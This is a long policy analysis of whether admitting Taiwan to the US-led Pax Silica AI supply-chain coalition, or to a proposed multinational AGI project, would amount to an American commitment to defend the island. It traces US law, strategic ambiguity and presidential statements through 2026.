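# Would admitting Taiwan to an allied AI project amount to a US promise to defend it?

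## What is the question, and why does it arise?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people, across the Taiwan Strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island but has never governed it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not recognise it as a state, and does not say whether American forces would fight if China attacked.

Since December 2025 the United States has also led Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI). Those supply chains run through Taiwan's chip factories, yet Taiwan takes part in the coalition but has not signed its founding declaration. American officials have hinted that it may sign later. Some researchers have proposed that allied governments go further and build advanced AI together. If Taiwan became a full member of the coalition or of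 such a joint project, the United States would have promised to cooperate with it on AI. Would that promise amount, in practice, to a promise to defend Taiwan?

### Taiwan, Beijing and Washington

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the victorious Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan, where it still uses that name. Washington continued to recognise the Republic of China as the legal government of China for thirty years, then switched recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, Washington also announced that it would withdraw its military personnel from the island and end a defence treaty in force since 1955.

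The United States and Taiwan kept a close relationship that Washington calls unofficial. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department. It uses US government staff to do much of the work of an embassy, and it signs agreements with its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO. The United States also kept selling arms to Taiwan under the Taiwan Relations Act (TRA) of 1979. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package, the largest ever.

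The *one-China principle* is Beijing's claim that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. The United States has a similarly named *one-China policy*, under which it "acknowledges" that claim without endorsing it.

Beijing says it would prefer to take control of Taiwan peacefully but reserves the right to use force, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* notes. According to a policy brief that Brookings published with RAND's China Research Center, the Communist Party can tolerate the island's present autonomy but would go to war over formal independence, meaning a legal declaration that Taiwan is not part of China, together with wide recognition from other states. Much of the contest is therefore about status, and Beijing works to isolate Taiwan internationally. A *rise in standing* is any step that gives Taiwan more official contact, recognition or institutional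 status. Signing a declaration alongside more than twenty governments would be such a step, even if the declaration dealt only with minerals and microchips.

### Strategic ambiguity

*Strategic ambiguity* is the US practice of not saying whether it would use force if China attacked Taiwan. According to Small Wars Journal, Joseph Nye, then a senior Pentagon official, told his hosts in Beijing in the mid-1990s that the American response would depend on the circumstances. He said that the US government itself did not know what it would do, and that "you don't know what we would do." The ambiguity is only about whether the US would use force. American officials say openly that they oppose any attempt to change the status quo by force, and they sell Taiwan arms to resist one.

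The practice began as a compromise. According to Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Washington wanted after 1979 to deter a Chinese attack, keep a close relationship with Taiwan, and deepen its cooperation with China against the Soviet Union.

Defenders of ambiguity expect it to restrain both China and Taiwan. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, sets out their reasoning. Chinese leaders who cannot tell how the United States would respond may assume the worst and hold back from attacking. Taiwanese leaders who cannot count on rescue have reason not to move towards independence, and as long as they do not, China has less reason to use force. *The Case for Maintaining Strategic Ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* (Chang-Liao and Fang, 2021) describes the same aims of discouraging Beijing from an unprovoked attack and Taipei from declaring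 independence, which specialists call *dual deterrence*.

Writers often use "ambiguity" and "dual deterrence" interchangeably, but The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) defines them separately. Ambiguity is one means of achieving dual deterrence. Washington could in principle speak plainly and still try to deter both China and Taiwan, for instance by promising to fight only if China attacked without provocation.

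Ambiguity about whether the US would defend Taiwan works only if Beijing thinks intervention likely enough to fear and Taipei thinks it too uncertain to rely on. Both governments watch the same American acts, so an act that makes one think intervention more likely may well do the same to the other. Arms sales and presidential remarks can plainly have this effect, but it is less obvious that admitting Taiwan to an AI coalition could.

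### Why an AI coalition would want Taiwan

AI depends on some of the most advanced logic chips available, and factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of them, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Most of that output comes from one company, TSMC, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes as the world's largest maker of advanced logic chips. The 90 per cent figure is for the whole island, not for TSMC alone. TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news service Focus Taiwan, but that market covers all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips.

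Other countries cannot quickly copy Taiwan's chip industry. More than 300 companies there cover every stage from design to packaging and testing, and they are close enough together to develop new techniques jointly. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, but in May 2026 only one of the six plants that TSMC plans in Arizona was running. The Stimson Center concludes that the United States could not secure the AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation. The Brookings–RAND brief cites a conservative estimate that the destruction of Taiwan's technology industry in a war would cost the United States $2 trillion.

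### Two kinds of allied AI project

An *allied AI project* is any AI effort by a limited group of governments. The term covers two very different kinds of project, and whether admitting Taiwan would amount to a US promise to defend it depends largely on which kind it joined.

Pax Silica is an example of a coalition whose members sign principles and coordinate supply. In its Declaration, published in full with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" in industries ranging from frontier AI models and semiconductors to mineral processing and energy. The passage that sounds closest to defence says they "intend" to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation", but the actions it then names are responding to unfair trade practices and improving security for investment.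 The Declaration creates no governing body, budget or voting procedure, and it does not commit the signatories to help one another if attacked. Singapore, one of the seven original signatories, calls it "non-binding" in its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

A joint body that owned computing centres and AI models would be a much heavier commitment. No such body exists, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed design for one. The note says that it is work in progress and that many of its specifics are probably wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

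Members would buy shares and vote in proportion to them. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founding members 15 per cent between them. Later investors could buy another 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold one encrypted part of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the United States could not take over the system alone.

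The design has a precedent in Intelsat, the organisation that built the global satellite communications network. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains, its member states invested capital, received returns on it, and had votes weighted by their use of the system.

The two kinds of project differ in what they mean for Taiwan's defence, partly because a joint body could put something new on the island, such as a data centre that several governments own. Signing the Pax Silica Declaration moves no equipment and transfers no property, and the factories that a war would endanger are in Taiwan whether or not it signs. Whether a joint body would place anything there depends on its terms. Forethought's note leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, though Taiwan could apply to join later, and would let only founders host data centres or hold parts of the weights.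 Taiwan could therefore become a voting member of a joint AGI project without hosting any of its shared property.

### What counts as membership

*Formal membership* means being a signatory or, in a joint body, a party with a vote. Governments can take part without it, as Taiwan has in Pax Silica in more than one way.

Taiwan was a "guest contributor" at the launch in December 2025, along with the European Union, Canada and the OECD (Chen, Wu and Gorin, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*, TaiwanPlus). Guests attend meetings without adopting anything. In January 2026, Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Declaration, according to Focus Taiwan. This made Taiwan an outside endorser, because the statement was separate from the Declaration and Taiwan's name did not appear beside those of the other governments. By the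 second summit, in June 2026, the European Union had become a signatory but Taiwan had not. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant".

"Joining Pax Silica" can mean different things, because the coalition has more than one document. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories of the Declaration by August 2026 and 35 of a separate AI Opportunity Statement, so at least ten countries had signed the statement but not the Declaration. A joint body could also allow different degrees of participation. Forethought would let companies buy non-voting shares, so a Taiwanese chipmaker might hold a stake in a project that Taiwan's government had not joined.

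### Three questions in one

To ask whether membership would be a promise to defend Taiwan is to ask at least three things:

- Would membership change what the law obliges the United States to do?
- Would it change what the United States is likely to do?
- Would it change what Beijing and Taipei believe the United States will do?

The answer to any one of these questions could be yes even if the answers to the others are no. They also require different kinds of evidence, and little of it is direct, because few writers have considered membership of an AI project together with the defence of Taiwan. Most of the relevant evidence comes from arguments about arms sales, official visits and trade agreements. Any conclusion drawn from those cases is an inference, and its strength depends on how closely they resemble membership of an AI project.

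The legal question is the easiest to settle, because the treaties, statutes and declarations are public. But the law is a poor guide to what the United States would do. It intervened in June 1950 to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, almost five years before its defence treaty with the island took effect.

No document can settle what the United States would do in a future war, and Nye's answer in Beijing suggests that American officials do not know. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from what the country has at stake and how it has behaved in earlier crises. The Stimson Center argues that AI cooperation could strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection that the island is supposed to get from American dependence on its chips. This is a claim about American interests, and hence about likely conduct, rather than about any obligation to Taiwan. But the United States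 already depends on those chips, so to find the effect of membership, one has to compare a Taiwan that has signed with one that makes the same chips but has not signed.

Beliefs about whether the United States would defend Taiwan can change even when law and official policy do not. In May 2026 President Trump made remarks about Taiwan that fed anxieties there about whether American support would last, according to the Congressional Research Service. The following month his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that policy had not changed. Such shifts in belief can affect Taiwan's own defence. The Brookings–RAND brief reports that Taiwanese who are confident the United States would respond to an attack are far more willing to support costly defence measures than those who are not.

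A *de facto security commitment* is an expectation that the United States would fight for Taiwan even though no treaty says so. It exists if Washington and Taipei share that expectation, or if Beijing holds it. Washington could therefore acquire a commitment just because Beijing believes in it, even if Washington never meant to give it and Taipei did not think it had received it.

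## What has the United States promised Taiwan, and how ambiguous is it now?

The United States has only once promised in writing to help defend Taiwan against attack, in a treaty that ended in 1980. The promises it still makes concern arms, unofficial relations and points it has not conceded to Beijing. They leave the decision to use force for later, and recent presidents have talked about that decision very differently.

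### From a treaty to a statute

The Mutual Defense Treaty of 1954 came into force in March 1955. In Article V, the United States and Taiwan each recognised that an armed attack on the other's territory in the West Pacific would endanger its own peace and safety, and declared that it would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". This committed Washington to act but let it choose how. The treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and gave the United States the right to station forces there.

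Either party could end the treaty with a year's notice. President Jimmy Carter gave notice when he recognised Beijing, and the treaty lapsed on 1 January 1980. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed congressional consent. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding that point, so in practice Carter ended a ratified defence treaty on his own.

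The replacement was the U.S. Congress's *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979), or TRA. The Carter administration's draft bill mostly covered how unofficial relations would work, and Congress added the security provisions.

Section 2(b) lists policies. Paragraph (4) requires the United States to regard any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means as a threat to the Western Pacific and "of grave concern". This includes boycotts and embargoes, so the paragraph covers economic coercion as well as invasion. But it doesn't require the United States to respond, so a president who only expressed grave concern would have complied with it.

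Paragraph (5) makes it US policy to provide Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character", but does not define which arms are defensive. Paragraph (6) makes it US policy to "maintain the capacity" to resist force or coercion that would jeopardise Taiwan's security or its social or economic system. This means keeping American forces able to resist, but it does not promise that the United States will use them.

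Section 3 is firmer. Under 3(a), the United States "will make available" the weapons and services that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". Section 3(b) leaves the type and quantity to the president and Congress, who must decide "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", with advice from the US military. The word "solely" excludes other considerations, such as what Beijing might offer in return for a smaller sale. But Congress set no amount, deadline or penalty, so a president who delays a sale can say he is still judging the need.

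Under Section 3(c), the president must promptly inform Congress of any threat to Taiwan and any resulting danger to American interests. The president and Congress then "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action". They might choose war, a naval escort, sanctions or a diplomatic protest. The treaty also mentions constitutional processes, but in it the United States declared that it would act, whereas the Act commits it only to deciding what action is appropriate.

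A commitment to supply arms is easily confused with a commitment to intervene. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026), describes the United States as obliged by law to help Taiwan defend itself but officially ambiguous about intervening. That is accurate if "help" means arms. Taiwan's foreign ministry calls the arms sales a "security commitment" set out in the Taiwan Relations Act, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). This is also a fair reading of section 3(a), but people who hear only that phrase may think it means troops.

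### The communiqués and the Six Assurances

The United States has also issued three joint communiqués with Beijing. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, it acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It also reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. In the second communiqué, which took effect in January 1979, it recognised the PRC as the sole legal government of China and said Americans would keep "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan.

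In the third communiqué, of August 1982, the United States stated that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan" and intended to reduce its sales gradually. This is hard to reconcile with section 3(a) of the TRA, under which Taiwan's needs determine the quantity of arms. President Ronald Reagan addressed the conflict in an internal memorandum that made any reduction conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution.

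While American diplomats were negotiating that text, Reagan also sent Taiwan what became known as the Six Assurances. The United States told Taiwan that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the TRA. It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on sovereignty over the island.

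The Congressional Research Service treats these texts together as the basis of American policy, but they differ in legal status. The TRA is a statute, but the communiqués and the assurances are statements by the executive that the Senate never ratified. In 2021 Congress described the TRA and the Six Assurances as "the foundation" of relations with Taiwan, in a provision that now appears as a note in the U.S. Code (2024). That provision is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force.

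Neither the communiqués nor the assurances add a duty for the United States to fight for Taiwan. They matter more for Taiwan's status, because they are the source of the rule that American relations with the island remain unofficial.

### Does the TRA contain the ambiguity?

People often say that the Taiwan Relations Act contains strategic ambiguity or requires it. One way to test this claim is to ask what a president could say in public without breaking the Act.

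The Taiwan Relations Act does not forbid a president to say that American forces would defend Taiwan, and that intention would fit the Act's policy of maintaining a capacity to resist. He could probably also say that they would not defend it, provided that he kept forces able to do so and continued supplying arms. Either statement would anticipate a decision that, under section 3(c), he shares with Congress once a danger arises. Because the Act postpones that decision, officials have a good reason not to announce one, but the Act does not require them to keep quiet about their intentions.

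The Act gives presidents discretion, and the ambiguity comes from their declining to say how they would use it. Finley (2026), in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, likewise describes arms supply as a legal obligation and the use of force as a question US leaders have left open. A president can therefore make the policy more or less ambiguous by speaking, without a vote in Congress. Signing an agreement can also change what others expect him to do, even when the text is about semiconductors.

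### Could Taiwan join an AI coalition under these rules?

The TRA does not forbid Taiwan from joining a coalition such as Pax Silica, and several provisions make it easier. Section 2(b)(1) makes it US policy to promote "extensive, close, and friendly" commercial and other relations. Section 4(b) extends to Taiwan US laws that refer to foreign countries or governments, and removes any requirement in US law for diplomatic relations or recognition. An agency authorised to run an AI programme with foreign governments could therefore run one with Taiwan.

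Under sections 6 and 10 of the Act, American agencies deal with Taiwan through AIT and a counterpart that Taiwan designates, currently TECRO, "in the manner and to the extent directed by the President". Section 12 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of any agreement to which AIT is a party, and subjects the agreement to the same congressional review as if an ordinary government agency had made it. An AI agreement made this way would be subject to that scrutiny but would not need to be a treaty.

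Section 4(d) bars anyone from using the Act to support Taiwan's exclusion or expulsion from "continued membership" in an international organisation. It protects memberships Taiwan already holds but does not oblige Washington to seek new ones. It may not cover Pax Silica, which has no governing body and might not count as an organisation.

Under the one-China policy, American officials have said since the 1990s that they do not support Taiwan's membership in organisations that require statehood. Taiwan has joined some that do not require it, including the World Trade Organization, as a "separate customs territory", and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), as "Chinese Taipei". A coalition that listed its members as "participants" or "economies" could admit Taiwan in the same way. Admitting Taiwan to a joint AI body created by treaty, in which member states vote, would be much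 harder to reconcile with current policy unless the founders wrote a special category for it.

Membership would not enlarge what the Taiwan Relations Act obliges the United States to do in a war. The Act's policy of maintaining a capacity to resist coercion already covers Taiwan's economic system, including its chip industry. A joint project could matter under section 3(c), which requires the president to report to Congress both threats to Taiwan and dangers to American interests. An American-owned data centre on the island would give him more to report. Congress would have a stronger reason to act, but no new duty to do so.

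### Biden's four statements

President Joe Biden said four times in just over a year that the United States would defend Taiwan. Each time, officials said US policy had not changed.

| Date | Occasion | What Biden said | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | ABC News interview | Named Taiwan alongside NATO members, Japan and South Korea as places where the United States would respond to an attack | An administration official said that policy had not changed |
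| October 2021 | CNN town hall | Asked whether the United States would come to Taiwan's defence: "Yes, we have a commitment to do that" | The White House said that he was not announcing a change |
| May 2022 | Press conference in Tokyo | Answered "Yes" when a reporter asked if he would get involved militarily | The White House and the defense secretary said that policy had not changed, and Biden repeated this the next day |
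| September 2022 | CBS *60 Minutes* | Said that US forces would defend the island if there were "an unprecedented attack" | The White House said that policy had not changed |

The first two statements were wrong as descriptions of the law. NATO members, Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, but Taiwan has had none since 1980. The TRA does not contain the kind of commitment Biden mentioned in October 2021.

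The statements are better evidence of what Biden himself intended. He was the person who would have given any order to defend Taiwan, and after the fourth time a slip of the tongue was no longer a convincing explanation. The officials who corrected him did not directly contradict him either. They said that *policy* was the same, which could be true if the policy was not to bind the country in advance and Biden was only predicting his own decision. Beijing and Taipei had to judge how much weight to give the president and how much to give his staff.

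Biden's statements bound nobody after he left office in January 2025. Events in 2026 showed that an expectation based on one president's statements can disappear under his successor.

### Trump in Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that Xi had asked him whether the United States would send forces to defend Taiwan, and that he had replied, "I don't talk about those things," according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Washington Post's account, quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *FPRI Experts React* (2026), was different. It said Trump did not respond to Xi's comments on Taiwan and moved on to the next topic. In both accounts, Trump gave Xi no answer, which is the traditional form of strategic ambiguity.

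Trump was more open about wars he did not want to fight. On 15 May he warned Taiwan against seeking independence in reliance on American support, and DW reported that he seemed to have no interest in joining a war triggered by such a move. This was consistent with dual deterrence, which has always included a warning to Taipei. But he also questioned the prospect of fighting a war over the island, as Kyiv Post's *Trump Warns Against Taiwan Independence After China Visit* notes, and said he wanted both sides to "cool down". Unlike Biden, who had spoken mainly to deter Beijing, Trump was now speaking mainly to restrain Taipei.

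The White House summary of the meeting did not mention Taiwan, Fox News reported, but China's foreign ministry quoted Xi as calling it the most important issue in US-China relations.

### Arms sales as a "negotiating chip"

Finley reports that the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan after the May summit, and that Trump called arms sales to the island a "very good negotiating chip" with China. The package would include missiles, anti-drone weapons and air-defence systems. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported on 19 November that Congress had approved the package in January and that it still awaited the president's final approval.

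In late September, David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said that Trump and Xi were still discussing future arms sales to Taiwan. He denied that Washington was withholding weapons to appease Xi. Perdue said Trump had told Xi that the sales were ordinary business and had asked whether China wanted to buy American weapons too.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with the TRA, under which Taiwan's needs are supposed to be the only basis for decisions on arms sales. They are also in tension with the Six Assurances. Washington told Taiwan in 1982 that it had *not agreed* to consult Beijing on arms sales, and a president who discusses them with Xi has not necessarily agreed to do so as a rule. But the assurance mattered to Taiwan because it kept Beijing out of the decision, and using arms sales as a negotiating chip gives Beijing some say in it.

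Other weapons were still reaching Taiwan. In mid-November ABC News reported that the $11 billion package from December 2025 was in progress and that Taiwan had received five long-delayed F-16V fighters since October. Taiwan's total backlog of American orders was almost $30 billion, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Some of the delays began before Trump took office. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence specialist in Taiwan, blames limited manufacturing capacity, since American forces have been using some of the same missiles in the war with Iran.

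Kuo's explanation is plausible for weapons that Washington has already agreed to sell. It is less convincing for the $14 billion package, which Trump had not decided on and had linked to bargaining with China. The uncertainty in American policy used to be mainly about whether the United States would fight. By late 2026 it was also about whether the United States would supply arms, the commitment with the firmest basis in law. If a president can hold back a sale that rests on a statute, he could more easily hold back, or trade away, an invitation to an AI coalition that no law requires him to issue.

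### "Does not support" and "opposes"

The second meeting took place at the White House on 24 September. According to Chinese state media, Xi urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". Gan and Jiang (2026) reported in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* that this was his first public call for Trump to change the American position, though China had asked for the change privately in 2025.

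The established US wording is that it "does not support" Taiwan's independence, which doesn't commit Washington to work against it. Jennifer Welch, a former China and Taiwan director on the National Security Council, told Gan and Jiang that to "oppose" independence would imply an active effort against it. She expected Beijing to use any such change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

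The change could also affect an AI coalition. Beijing treats many gains in Taiwan's standing as steps towards independence. If Washington declared that it opposed independence, Beijing could argue that inviting Taiwan to sign alongside sovereign governments contradicted that declaration. That argument is weaker under the present wording, because the United States has promised only not to support independence and has never accepted Beijing's view of which steps lead to it.

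Trump did not publicly adopt Xi's wording in September. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted that the American summary again left out Taiwan. The two leaders did not discuss the island in detail, according to Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*. Perdue stated the policy in an interview the day after the summit, saying that the United States stood by the one-China policy, the TRA, the three communiqués and the Six Assurances. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, he also said that the wording had not changed and that Washington did not support independence (張 (2026), in *中方稱川習會習近平要求川普「反台獨」*).

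### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi tells Trump that the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to US-China relations, and Trump replies that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

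ABC News, which also took its account of the exchange from Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying that the United States "must keep doing the right thing". The extra "keep" would suggest that Xi was fairly satisfied with American conduct, which at that point included holding up the arms package.

There is less to compare on the American side, because the quotation from Trump comes from Chinese state media. Chiu Chui-cheng, who heads the Taiwanese government's council on mainland policy, said on 20 November that initial checks had found the reports "not true" and that it was up to the United States to explain what had been said. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his remarks in *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动* (张 and 郭, 2026), along with reactions from Taiwanese politicians and mainland scholars.

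One of those scholars, Zheng Jian of Xiamen University, overstated the change when he argued that the sentence was significant because Washington had moved from saying such things in private to repeating them in public. Perdue had said the same on television in September, and the Biden administration had used the same words. Ma Wen-chun, a legislator from Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang, accepted that the wording was old but thought it now showed that Washington cared more about cooperation with China than about Taiwan. Even if Xinhua quoted Trump accurately, he gave Xi the established wording rather than the "opposes" that Xi had asked for two months earlier.

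Cooperation below the presidential level had meanwhile become more visible. In the summer the American Institute in Taiwan published a photograph of joint patrols by the American and Taiwanese coast guards, which ABC News called a rare acknowledgement of direct defence cooperation. Over the past five years, polls by the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-funded Taiwanese think tank, have consistently found that about half of Taiwan's public expects the United States to send soldiers if China invades and about half does not.

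Those five years include Biden's statements of May and September 2022 and Trump's warnings. If such direct presidential statements left the balance of opinion roughly unchanged, Taiwan's signature on an AI declaration seems unlikely to shift it much. The polls do not measure how Chinese leaders interpreted the same events.

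## Where does Taiwan stand in US-led AI coalitions and in plans for a joint AI project?

By mid-November 2026 Taiwan had taken part in both Pax Silica summits and signed a statement with the United States endorsing the coalition's principles. It had not signed the founding Declaration of December 2025 or the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Forethought's design for a joint AGI project would let Taiwan join, but not as a founder.

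### Taiwan's first year in Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists seven governments that signed the Declaration there: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Taipei Times gives eight original signatories, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* names nine founding countries by including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which signed later. Japan's list is the safest to use because Japan took part in the summit.

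Taiwan attended as a guest. When a Taiwanese journalist asked whether it could become a full participant, Helberg asked for room to "let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", the Taipei Times reported. He added that the organisers expected several new members in the first quarter of 2026. He did not say what was sensitive. Taiwan's status is the obvious candidate, since nobody doubted that its chip industry belonged in the coalition, but Washington and Taipei were also negotiating over tariffs and investment that winter.

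On 27 January 2026, AIT and TECRO signed the joint statement endorsing the Declaration's principles during the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a series of US–Taiwan talks that began in November 2020. Helberg and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, led the two delegations, which also discussed critical minerals, certification of drone components, tax barriers to investment and responses to economic coercion. Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry.

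Only the United States and Taiwan were parties to that statement, so Japan, Australia and the other signatories of the Declaration made no commitment to Taiwan through it. Washington could also present the statement as another product of an unofficial dialogue that three administrations had continued. Listing Taiwan among governments would be harder to present that way.

Meanwhile, other countries signed the Declaration itself. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. ThePrint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India signed on 20 February during an AI summit in New Delhi. On 16 April Helberg announced that the Philippines had joined.

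Taiwan's government asked openly to be included. In March, Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim told the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting of American legislators and technology executives, in a recorded speech: "We welcome the opportunity to participate in the U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative" (Lin 2026, *VP Hsiao highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration*). She argued that Taiwan contributed to every layer of American AI hardware, and cited Taiwan's promise of $250 billion in private investment in American chip and AI production and another $250 billion in government credit guarantees.

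Hsiao then described Chinese pressure by air and sea. She praised provisions in a US defence law for developing drones jointly with Taiwan, saying they marked a shift towards "a true defense-industry partnership". She did not claim that joining Pax Silica would bring American protection, but she argued for both AI and defence cooperation in the same speech to an American audience, and listeners in Beijing could easily treat them as a single programme.

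Taiwan sent Isabel Hou, a deputy minister of digital affairs, to the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Taiwan attended but was not one of the 24 signatories counted by the State Department, according to *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. A department spokesperson told CNA's English service, Focus Taiwan, that Taiwan's advanced manufacturing "plays a key role in fueling the AI revolution", but did not address Taiwan's membership.

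After the summit, Taiwan's foreign ministry said that working with the United States and other partners on supply chains would strengthen the international influence of Taiwanese industry and so widen Taiwan's "international space", CNA reported. The phrase refers to Taiwan's ability to take part in world affairs despite Beijing's efforts to isolate it. Taipei therefore already saw attending the summit, even without signing, as a rise in its standing.

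Writers disagree about whether to call Taiwan a member. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a grouping of 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Leaving out Taiwan gives 25 signatories, which matches ITIF's figure for August. Bean apparently counted all participants, while the State Department counted only signatories. A source that describes Taiwan as "in" Pax Silica could therefore mean that it signed or only that it takes part.

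The European Union's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration weakens any argument that the Declaration's form excludes Taiwan. The EU was a guest in December, like Taiwan, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed on the EU's behalf on 25 June. A guest can therefore become a signatory within about six months, and a signatory need not be a state. The precedent is imperfect, because the EU consists of states and no government claims it as territory.

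Canada was also a guest in December, and Bean reports that critics still fault the coalition for leaving Canada out. Worry about Beijing is unlikely to explain Canada's exclusion, so Taiwan's missing signature is weaker evidence of American caution than it looks. Helberg's talk of sensitive conversations does suggest such caution, though.

### What the signatories of Pax Silica undertake

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text of the Declaration, which opens with a shared commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". The signatories then recall President Trump's call for the United States to "forge enduring economic alliances". The word "economic" limits "alliances", a loaded term where Taiwan is concerned, and the purpose of these alliances is to spread trusted technology and secure free enterprise.

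Signatories commit to a policy direction, which Focus Taiwan describes as reducing excessive dependencies, including on China, and building links with suppliers that follow fair market practices. As its wording about encouraging and intending suggests, the Declaration imposes no quotas, deadlines or penalties. A government that signed and kept buying Chinese minerals would disappoint its partners but break no legal obligation. Bean lists this lack of binding force among the main criticisms of the coalition.

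The second summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is more about regulation than supply chains. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict rules on AI. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, however, the signatories only "express our desire to pursue" an approach to AI that promotes enterprise and innovation. Focus Taiwan reported on the opening day that participating governments were expected to sign, but did not say whether that included Taiwan. Signing it would raise Taiwan's profile a little, but the text concerns how governments regulate AI at home.

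The Declaration's signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, which have defence treaties with the United States, and India and Singapore, which do not. India and Singapore did not gain an American promise of defence by signing, which is good evidence that a signature alone does not carry one. This evidence is not conclusive for Taiwan, because outsiders already wonder whether the United States would go to war for Taiwan and had no such question about Singapore. A signature could therefore mean more in Taiwan's case.

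The coalition has begun to produce plans for physical projects. When the Philippines joined, the State Department outlined plans for an "Economic Security Zone" of 16.2 square kilometres at New Clark City, north of Manila. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* calls it the initiative's first infrastructure project. The zone's planners want to use the country's minerals, electronics factories and closeness to Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

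In March the State Department also said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. In August it invited bids to build a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that announcing plans to spend money does not appropriate it, and found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

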